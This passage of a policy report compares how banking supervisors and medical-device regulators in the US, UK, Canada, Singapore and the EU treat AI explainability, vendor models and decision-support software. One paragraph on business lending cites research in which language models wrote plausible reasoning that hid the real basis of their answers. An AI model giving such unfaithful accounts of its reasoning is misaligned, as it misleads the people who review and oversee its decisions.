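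Explanation matters most in validation. Suppose the default-prediction model has an excellent record, but a validator finds that it favours companies with long annual reports because large companies, which write longer reports, defaulted less often in the training data. The model will start to fail if small companies use AI to produce long reports, and comparing past predictions with past defaults would not have revealed the problem. The American agencies accept that when validators cannot follow a model's theory, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical, so a bank can validate a model that it cannot fully explain.

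### The United States: a new text that leaves out generative AI

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. At the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC rescinded its handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

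The new text is looser. *Key changes under federal banking agencies' revised model risk*, by the law firm Davis Polk, calls it "more principles-based". The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets banks decide the timing. The agencies add that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

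A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their general risk management for these tools. The agencies promised to ask the industry for information about AI and model risk "in the near future", but the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

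The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners. It covers AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence", and is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, including those used in credit decisions. Examiners are to look at a system's potential consequences and its freedom to act rather than its technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk, and the framework sets no enforceable standards.

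### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. It covers banks incorporated in the UK that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, but not the British branches of foreign banks. The PRA's definition of a model closely follows the American one of 2011, but it also allows a model's output to be qualitative, so a tool that writes a credit assessment can count as a model even if it produces no numbers. Under the statement, poor explainability can make a model more complex, and so subject to closer checks. The statement sets expectations rather than rules, but the PRA expects a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for meeting them.

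Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has rewritten its guideline with similar effect. The previous version applied to deposit-taking institutions. It defined a model as something that generates "quantitative estimates", according to Deeth Williams Wall's *OSFI New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines*. The new definition names AI and machine learning, and Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) describes it as covering all methods that process input data to generate results. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* will apply to banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies from 1 May 2027. Institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI replied in the letter accompanying the guideline that it had added some for every stage of a model's life. The guideline is not legislation, but OSFI assesses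 institutions against it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) organised its guidelines around AI instead of models. The guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls during a system's life start a year later. The 2025 draft listed transparency and explainability among those controls. MAS guidelines are not binding law, but how well an institution follows them can affect the authority's assessment of its risk.

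The main new text in the EU is a statute, the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, published a comparison of the Act with EU banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The Act lets banks meet some duties, such as keeping documentation and logs, through the internal controls that banking law already requires. The comparison has no legal force, but banks must make every effort to follow the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination. Under these guidelines, a bank that uses automated models in credit decisions should understand the models' methods, data and limitations.

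| Text | Who it covers | What it covers | Explainability | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Complex methods that produce quantitative estimates, but not generative AI | One way to check a design | Not enforceable | 17 April 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | UK banks that use their own capital models | Quantitative methods with numerical or qualitative output | Affects a model's complexity rating | Supervisory expectation | 17 May 2024 |
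| Canada, E-23 | Banks, insurers, trust and loan companies | Methods that turn data into results, including AI | Guidance at every stage | Supervisory expectation | 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore, AI guidelines | All financial institutions | All AI, including agents | A control in the 2025 draft | Non-binding, but affects risk assessment | 7 October 2027 and 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Providers and deployers, including banks | AI systems, with credit scoring of individuals as high-risk | Instructions and documentation for high-risk systems | Binding law | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

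### What banks can explain in practice

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), studied whether banks can meet such expectations. Its paper *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues, 2025) found that few national authorities had comprehensive guidelines on model risk, and that most of those guidelines covered explainability only implicitly, through requirements on documentation and validation. Supervisors wrote them with simpler models in mind, and the usual explanation tools work poorly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

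Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that supervisors should accept some loss of explainability where a model performs better and the bank has strong safeguards, such as close monitoring and human oversight. For models that determine a bank's capital, they suggest limiting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or setting a floor under the capital requirements it produces. This seems sensible, since a floor limits the damage from an error nobody understands. A floor works less well for lending, where errors harm individual borrowers as well as the bank's capital.

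The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in the UK in 2024 and found that 75 per cent already used AI, including 94 per cent of international banks. Of the firms using AI, 81 per cent applied some method of explanation. The most common methods were measures of how much each input mattered, at 72 per cent, and Shapley values, at 64 per cent. Yet only 34 per cent of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46 per cent said they partly understood it, mainly because other companies supplied some of the models. Third parties supplied a third of all uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022.

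The firms assessed themselves. The survey is also two years old, so the share of outside models is probably higher now. Still, the figures show that most firms had explanation tools, but the tools did not enable them to understand models they had bought.

### A vendor's language model in business lending

An American bank with subsidiaries in London, Toronto, Frankfurt and Singapore might want to use a technology company's language model in its lending. The model would read companies' accounts, bank statements and business plans, then draft the assessment on which a loan officer bases a decision.

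The bank can document what it uses the model for, the instructions it gives the model, the files it sends, the answers it receives and the results of its own tests. The vendor usually withholds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the full training data and many of its internal tests. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give some documentation, including the type and origin of the training data, to companies that build on those models, but it protects trade secrets.

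The missing training data complicates testing as well as paperwork. The bank can give the model loan files from 2022 and compare its assessments with what happened, but the training data may include news reports about the companies that later failed. The model would then appear to predict failures that were already in its training data. Without that data, the bank cannot find out which companies are affected. It can remove names from the files, though a distinctive business may still be recognisable, or test only on loans whose outcomes came after the model's training ended. The second method is more reliable but gives the bank little evidence at first, because loans take time to go bad.

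Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem either, because the reasons are also model output. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models chose "A" more often and wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but a bank still can't offer a supervisor a fluent justification as evidence.

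Supervisors expect banks to take responsibility for vendors' models even when vendors withhold details. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still treats validating the product as sound practice. The PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that vendors' models have been validated to the bank's own standards. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that institutions in Singapore answer for AI in their services even if a third party developed or operates it.

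The bank's legal position differs between offices. The American guidance on vendors' models does not apply because the model is generative, but the OCC's examiner framework does. The London subsidiary has to treat the tool as a model if the subsidiary uses its own capital models, and the Toronto and Singapore subsidiaries will be in a similar position in 2027. In Frankfurt, the rules depend on the borrower. The AI Act's high-risk category covers assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it excludes loans to limited companies but probably includes loans to sole traders. The bank could either avoid using the tool for sole traders in the EU or meet the high-risk duties for them.

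### Designs that follow

The most effective design limits the language model's role in the assessment. Suppose a company reports €520,000 of cash income and owes €400,000 a year in loan payments. Its income covers the payments 1.30 times, above the bank's minimum of 1.25. But €60,000 of that income came from selling delivery vans, which the company cannot do every year. Without it, the ratio is 1.15, below the minimum. A language model that writes the whole assessment could miss that the van income is not recurring and still produce a convincing text.

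The bank can therefore limit the model to finding figures and drafting descriptions, with a link from each figure to its source page. Ordinary software calculates the ratio, and the model does not recommend a decision. This design also lowers the risk under the OCC's approach, which treats internal drafting as less risky than systems that can act.

A bank can check its model against a second one, called a challenger. The challenger could be a simple scorecard that uses a few figures from the company's audited accounts, where the sale of vans appears separately from trading income. An officer then investigates any case in which the two models give different results. The bank can fully explain the challenger, so validators can use it as a benchmark of the sort that American agencies accept in place of a theoretical review. The comparison won't catch errors that both models share, such as those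 caused by false accounts.

Human sign-off is the design that banks and regulators mention most, and its value depends on whether officers check the drafts. A bank can measure this by planting known errors in some of them. If officers catch 22 out of 40, the sign-off removes 55 per cent of errors. If 3 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, about 1.4 per cent of drafts would still go out with one. A bank that records only that an officer clicked "approve" cannot estimate how many errors get through.

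For every loan, the bank logs the input, the instructions, the model version, the output and the officer's changes. The version matters because a vendor can update the model at any time. If the bank tests one version on 300 files and finds no serious errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1 per cent on similar files. An update makes that evidence unreliable, so the contract should let the bank stay on a fixed version until it has repeated the test. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the bank should run each file several times.

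None of these measures requires the vendor to reveal the model's weights. The bank explains to supervisors the system it controls around the model, and treats the model as a component with measured errors. That is probably the best the bank can do at present, and it suits a drafting tool much better than a model that decides on loans by itself.

### Does flexible guidance converge more easily than law?

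Supervisors can borrow one another's guidance without legislation, and there is good evidence that they have. The PRA adopted much of the wording of the 2011 American definition of a model, and Canada's earlier guideline used a similar one. The texts share a cycle of inventory, validation and monitoring, and because they state aims rather than detailed procedures, the bank can meet several of them with one set of tests and documents. Detailed statutes are harder to satisfy together, as with the different disclosure lists in the AI Act and Brazil's bill.

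But supervisors can withdraw guidance as easily as they copy it. The American agencies excluded generative AI from their guidance in April 2026, and Singapore included it in its own less than six months later. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, describes international approaches to model and AI risk as "increasingly divergent". The EBA's mapping suggests that a statute can fit with supervisory practice if its drafters plan for it, although the EBA compared EU rules only with each other, not with those of other countries.

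Critics reply that flexibility leaves banks unsure what supervisors expect. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April text leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts the regulators' point that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, but stresses that banks must still manage its risks. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank may therefore not learn what its supervisor expects until an inspection.

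The campaign group Better Markets makes a sharper complaint about the November framework. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), it objects that the OCC did not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk. In the first objection, Better Markets overlooks the refusal notices that American law already requires, and the framework does not change banks' legal obligations. The second objection is stronger because the framework mentions only what boards "may" do, which gives examiners little basis for holding a bank to account.

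State authorities have started to provide more detailed guidance. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79 per cent of American banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Canadian institutions have asked OSFI for more guidance on explainability, which suggests that banks do not always want the most flexible guidance.

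Both sides are partly right. Guidance has converged on how to manage a model but not on which systems count as models, which a bank needs to know before it buys one. The cheapest option for the bank in the example is probably to build the tool for London, Toronto and Singapore and use the same controls in New York, where no text requires them. Smaller American banks have no foreign supervisor pushing them towards that standard, so the flexible federal text leaves more to their judgment.

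## Medical software sold in the United States and Europe

Doctors need explanations more urgently than bank supervisors do, because a doctor has to decide whether to follow the software's advice for the patient she is treating. In the United States, her ability to check the advice also helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The EU treats most such software as a device regardless of how well it explains its advice.

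Suppose a company sells a program that looks for undiagnosed heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. The program reads electronic health records, including blood tests, past diagnoses and doctors' notes. When it flags a breathless 71-year-old man, it recommends that his family doctor order an ultrasound scan of his heart.

### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and developers usually need its clearance before selling software that counts as one. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software out of the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded.

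To avoid being classed as a device, software must first meet a condition on its input. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. The heart-failure program meets this condition if it reads only blood-test results and the text of a radiologist's report. If it reads the ultrasound images or the electrical trace of the heartbeat, it is a device, whatever explanation it gives. The FDA also counts repeated measurements as a pattern, so a program that analysed a week of readings from a heart-rate patch would probably fail too.

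The software must also work with medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines. The FDA interprets this as information that doctors would normally discuss when making the decision, and whose relevance they understand and accept. Breathlessness and blood tests clearly qualify. But if the developer's model had learned that people who often cancel appointments are more likely to have heart failure, the program might not meet this requirement, even if the prediction was accurate.

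The software's recommendations must support a health professional in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. A version that advised patients directly would not qualify, and the training organisation CITI Program describes software for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

The last test requires the developer to intend that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the wording. The FDA judges the developer's intent from the software's design, labelling and marketing. The test does not require proof that doctors actually check the basis of the recommendations.

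The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, the patients it suits, the data it needs, how it works, and how well it performed in testing. The screen should also show the facts behind each recommendation and any gaps in them. For the 71-year-old, the program could show the level of a blood marker that rises in heart failure, the date of the test, the note about his breathing, and a link to a guideline that recommends a scan at that level. Because kidney disease can raise the same marker, the program should also show that his record has no recent kidney test.

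A doctor can review all of this if the program simply applies the guideline. If it uses a model with 400 inputs, she can check the facts and the guideline but not the weight the model gave each fact. The developer can list the inputs that mattered most, but the ranking depends on the comparison chosen, as it does for refused borrowers. The FDA asks for a plain-language account of the method rather than the code, so a complex model can qualify. It is unclear how independent the doctor's review would then be.

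### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance on these tests, the FDA favoured software that offered several options. It considered a program that named a single diagnosis or treatment to be a device, on the grounds that such a program directed the doctor rather than supporting her. Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, objected that such conditions arguably had no basis in the statute.

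On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, a program can now give just that one, provided it passes the other tests. The FDA allows this through "enforcement discretion", meaning the software may still legally be a device but the agency doesn't intend to apply the device rules to it. The old guidance gave developers a reason to pad the list, so a program might have added lung disease and anaemia to the 71-year-old's results even when his record clearly pointed to heart failure.

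The FDA is also less categorical than before about scores for the risk of a particular disease, but its view of urgent decisions has not softened much. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. The reasoning is that a doctor with only minutes to act can't review the basis of the advice, however clearly the software presents it. A version of the heart program that warned emergency staff of imminent collapse would therefore be a device.

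Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley calls the updates incremental, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the framework as intact, though with room for new kinds of output. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider the changes "more than minor" and find it unusual that the FDA made them without public comment. They point out that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a boost to innovation in AI, although the guidance never mentions AI. The disagreement is mostly about which changes to count. Only Congress can change the four tests, and it has not, but the FDA did change what the doctor may see on the screen, which matters more to a developer.

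The new freedom may not last, however. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes that the guidance is non-binding. The FDA loosened its policy without consultation and could tighten it the same way. A company that relies on the single-answer policy should probably keep ready a version that offers several options.

### The EU's Rule 11

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease in individual patients. The regulation has no exemption for advice that a doctor can check. The heart program is therefore a device in Europe even in the version that is exempt in the United States.

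Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but for the higher classes they need a certificate from an independent organization, which EU law calls a notified body.

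| Version of the heart program | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Reads records in a family practice and lists possible causes with evidence | Probably exempt | Device, class IIa or IIb |
| Same, but names heart failure as the only likely cause | FDA probably won't apply device rules, if nothing else is clinically appropriate | Device, class IIa or IIb |
| Warns emergency staff of imminent collapse | Device | Device, class IIb or III |
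| Reads ultrasound images or heartbeat traces | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Sends advice directly to patients | Usually a device | Device, class IIa or higher |

The choice of class also matters under the AI Act, which automatically treats a device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs an outside certificate. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that only a narrow group of self-certified devices may avoid this classification. A record-reading program that needs no federal clearance in the United States is therefore subject to two of the EU's strictest product laws.

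### Article 13 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, in this case hospitals and clinics, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known risks, the data it needs, the arrangements for human oversight, and any changes the provider has planned in advance. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of patients.

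Accuracy figures can mislead without information about the patients. Suppose the heart program catches 80 per cent of people with heart failure and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those without it. Among 1,000 breathless patients in family practices, of whom 50 have the disease, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 30 per cent of its flags are right. In a heart clinic where 400 out of 1,000 have the disease, it flags 320 correctly and 60 wrongly, so about 84 per cent are right. A doctor can't interpret a flag without knowing which setting she is in, so the instructions have to describe the intended patients along with the accuracy.

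Article 13 does not require a reason for each result. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could therefore comply by supplying good instructions with a black-box model, without explaining why the program flagged a particular patient. The American exemption is more demanding in this respect, because the clinician should be able to review each recommendation. EU data protection law might still entitle the patient to an explanation if the decision was solely automated, but a doctor normally makes it.

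Medical device makers wanted the Digital Omnibus to stop the AI Act from applying directly to their products. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of its Annex I. For products covered by Section B, lawmakers are to add the requirements through the product's own legislation. The European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise left them in Section A. The makers got only a later start date for the requirements, August 2028.

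DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that lawmakers had moved machinery to Section B but not medical devices. It estimated that the move would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. This is a lobby group's upper bound for machinery, so it is weak evidence of what medical device makers will pay.

*Artificial intelligence*, by Team-NB, the association of certification bodies for medical devices, gives a calmer account. Manufacturers go through one integrated assessment under both laws, and the Omnibus did not change that. Moving devices to Section B would not have removed the requirements, since the EU would have written them into device law. Team-NB worries about capacity, because certification bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can assess devices that contain AI, and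 the extension gave them only one more year. If they are not ready, finished products will be delayed.

### Designing for both markets

The developer's most useful decision is probably to separate the part of the program that reads records and advises the doctor from the part that reads ultrasound images. If the company sells them together as one function, the image reading makes the combined function a device in the United States. If it keeps them separate, it can sell the record reader there without clearance while the FDA reviews the image reader. The EU would certify both, so the only benefit of separating them there is smaller files to update.

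The same evidence panel can be used in both markets. It helps software qualify for an exemption under American law, and in Europe it helps to meet Article 13's aim that users can interpret the output. The markets differ more on the number of answers the software gives. European device law does not make an exemption depend on offering several options, so the developer can choose between a list and a single answer on clinical grounds and then check that the choice fits FDA policy. A ranked list with the evidence for and against each cause probably works in both markets.

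It is harder to use one design in both markets when the software gives urgent alerts. A company that wants to avoid FDA clearance may leave these alerts out of the American product, or have the software check records overnight and show any flags at the patient's next appointment. The European version, already certified as a device, could include a fast alert, although this might push it into a higher risk class. If the program can detect a dangerous decline within minutes, the company should seek clearance rather than delay the alert to avoid review.

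The markets also differ in their rules for updates. Suppose a laboratory changes its equipment and its readings of the blood marker rise by 10 per cent. The program now flags too many people, and the developer wants to retrain it. If the product is exempt in the United States, the developer can update it at any time without telling the FDA. A device may need new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, however, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. The plan would specify which data the developer will use for retraining, which tests the new model must pass, and what happens if it fails. The developer can then release updates that fit the plan without asking the FDA again.

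Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning after sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it and the certification body assessed it at the start. EU device law offers no equally clear shortcut, and a certification body normally has to approve significant changes. Most developers avoid the problem by freezing the model and releasing tested updates at intervals. A developer that sells one version in both markets has to wait for the slower approval, while separate versions could mean that the same patient's record is flagged in Boston but not in Berlin for several months.

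Labelling and advertising have to match the design. A company that claims the exemption cannot advertise that its program "detects heart failure so you don't have to", because that encourages the reliance the exemption rules out. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) stresses that the FDA now expects clear, accessible documentation from developers who want their software to stay outside the device definition. A European manufacturer already has to include instructions with the product, so it can write one technical description and adapt the claims for each market.

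### The American label for predictive tools

The FDA does not review exempt tools, so hospitals that use them have no FDA review to consult. From January 2025, a separate federal rule partly filled that gap. The rule, HTI-1, was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency of the US health department that certifies electronic health record software. It required developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software to disclose facts about the tool, called source attributes, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified software.

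Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 attributes, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it suits, what data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performs, and how its developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from the software itself, either on the screen or through a link. If the heart program came with a certified record system, a doctor could click through to find out whether its training data included people over 80.

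In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged doctors to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" Less than two years later, it repealed the requirement to provide them in its HTI-5 rule, finalised on 26 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Developers must keep providing the attributes until then. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends the duty to manage the tools' risks.

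ONC first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that after public comments the agency removed only 14 and revised seven. It kept its plan to drop the AI disclosures, arguing that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the agency had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness.

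Nonalgorithmic accepts that few doctors read the descriptions at the bedside but argues, like some commenters on the proposal, that the main readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. That seems right, and it means that counting how often doctors opened the page measures the wrong audience. In a February letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, a comparison that fits staff choosing software for a hospital better than doctors treating a patient. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the AI disclosures cost.

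The best argument for disclosure comes from a tool that American hospitals used before the rule existed. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model that Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, provided to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it triggered alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. On the standard measure of how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. A label would not have corrected the model, but it would have shown hospitals which population Epic's figures came from and prompted them to test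 the model on their own patients.

After December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in its purchase contract. Large hospital groups can insist on it, but a rural clinic will probably accept the standard terms. Developers that also sell in Europe will have to prepare much of this information for Article 13 anyway, so withholding it from American customers will save them little work.

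### Common principles among regulators

Regulators disagree on which medical software to regulate, but they have tried to agree on what users should know. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which defines transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its purpose, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The agencies ask developers to consider who needs this information, why, when and in what form. The intended audience for this information includes patients, administrators and insurers as well as doctors. The agencies also recommend giving information at the point of use, for example through an on-screen warning when a patient differs from those in the training data.

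With the words "when available," the three regulators agreed that developers should explain how a device reached a result if they can, without ruling out devices whose results nobody can explain. Like Article 13, the principles emphasize a device's purpose, performance and limits more than the reasons for individual results. They are not binding, and a developer can use one set of materials to follow them in all three countries.

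The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the United States, the EU, the UK, China, Japan and Brazil, adopted ten principles on good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on a set that the same three agencies issued in 2021. One principle asks developers to give users clear, essential information. Extending the principles from three regulators to the whole forum took about three years, which is quick by the standards of international law, but they set only general aims, with no required format or list of information to provide.

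The EU and the United States have applied earlier work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum differently. In 2014 the forum sorted medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and by whether the software diagnoses, guides care or only informs it. EU guidance on Rule 11 uses the same grid, but puts software that only informs decisions about minor conditions in class IIa, while the forum put it in its lowest category. The United States uses the same terms but exempts much of that software.

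National regulators can also drop the shared texts. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026, the day after it revised its guidance on decision support, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, a document the forum had written. Common principles therefore help most with the parts of a product that no regulator objects to, such as the description of training data. Developers still have to ask each regulator whether their product is a device.

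### What the public can find out

Transparency rules do not guarantee informative documents. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, examined the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices. Each device received a point for each of 17 items it reported, such as the source of its training data and its accuracy, and the average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the three regulators issued their principles in 2021.

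An earlier review, *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), found similar gaps in the information about patients. Only 3.6 per cent of the 692 device summaries it covered reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies. A hospital with many Black or Asian patients usually could not tell from the summary whether anyone had tested the device on people like them.

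Both reviews used summaries that companies write for the public. The FDA receives far more information, and buyers receive instructions that may contain some of the missing facts, so the low scores do not prove that the devices are poorly tested. A score that weights all 17 items equally also counts a missing accuracy figure the same as a missing detail about the model's design. But buyers comparing devices before a purchase have to start with the summaries, which are a poor basis for comparison.

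European documentation is no better. In *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check* (2024), Fehr, Citro, Malpani and colleagues assessed the public documentation of 14 class IIb radiology products with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU law. The products scored between 6.4 and 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1 per cent. The biggest gaps included training data and limits on use. The sample is small, and the study covers only what the vendors had made public.

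Peer-reviewed evidence for these products has become more common. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. A follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues, *AI in Radiology: 173 Commercially Available Products and Their Scientific Evidence* (2025), found such studies for 66 per cent of the products on sale in 2023, up from 36 per cent. No disclosure rule forced most of these companies to publish, but hospitals had begun to ask for evidence, and a published study helps sell the product.

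The EU's new law will not close the gap in public information by itself. Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers, and device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A journalist or patient group could therefore find an official summary, though perhaps a thin one, of an FDA-cleared class II heart program but no equivalent for the European version. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft that suggested adding a model card, a short standard description of an AI system, to its public summaries. If companies had to fill in every field, model cards would make products easier to compare than another set of principles would.

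### Do explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model?

The American exemption rests on the idea that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will not depend on it too heavily. Researchers have tested a version of that idea by giving clinicians advice from a deliberately faulty model.

The best-known experiment is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). It tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with advice from an ordinary model, and some with advice from a model with a built-in bias, such as predicting pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. A random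 half also saw explanations, which were coloured patches on the chest X-ray marking the areas that influenced the model. The biased model's patches often lay on parts of the image unrelated to the disease, so an alert clinician could have noticed the fault.

| Advice shown | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
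| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On these averages, a model with explanations would help overall if it was faulty in fewer than about a third of cases, and a model without them if it was faulty in fewer than about a fifth. The gap between those thresholds is as uncertain as the averages used to calculate it. A real fault would also affect particular groups of patients, such as everyone over 80, who would be worse off even if the average improved.

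The participants worked online on written cases, outside their usual routine, and could not examine patients. Coloured patches are also a poor form of explanation because they show which areas influenced the model but not why, whereas the FDA expects developers to describe the data, the method and the evidence. The experiment therefore does not test the exemption directly, but it gives good reason to doubt that just any visible explanation is enough.

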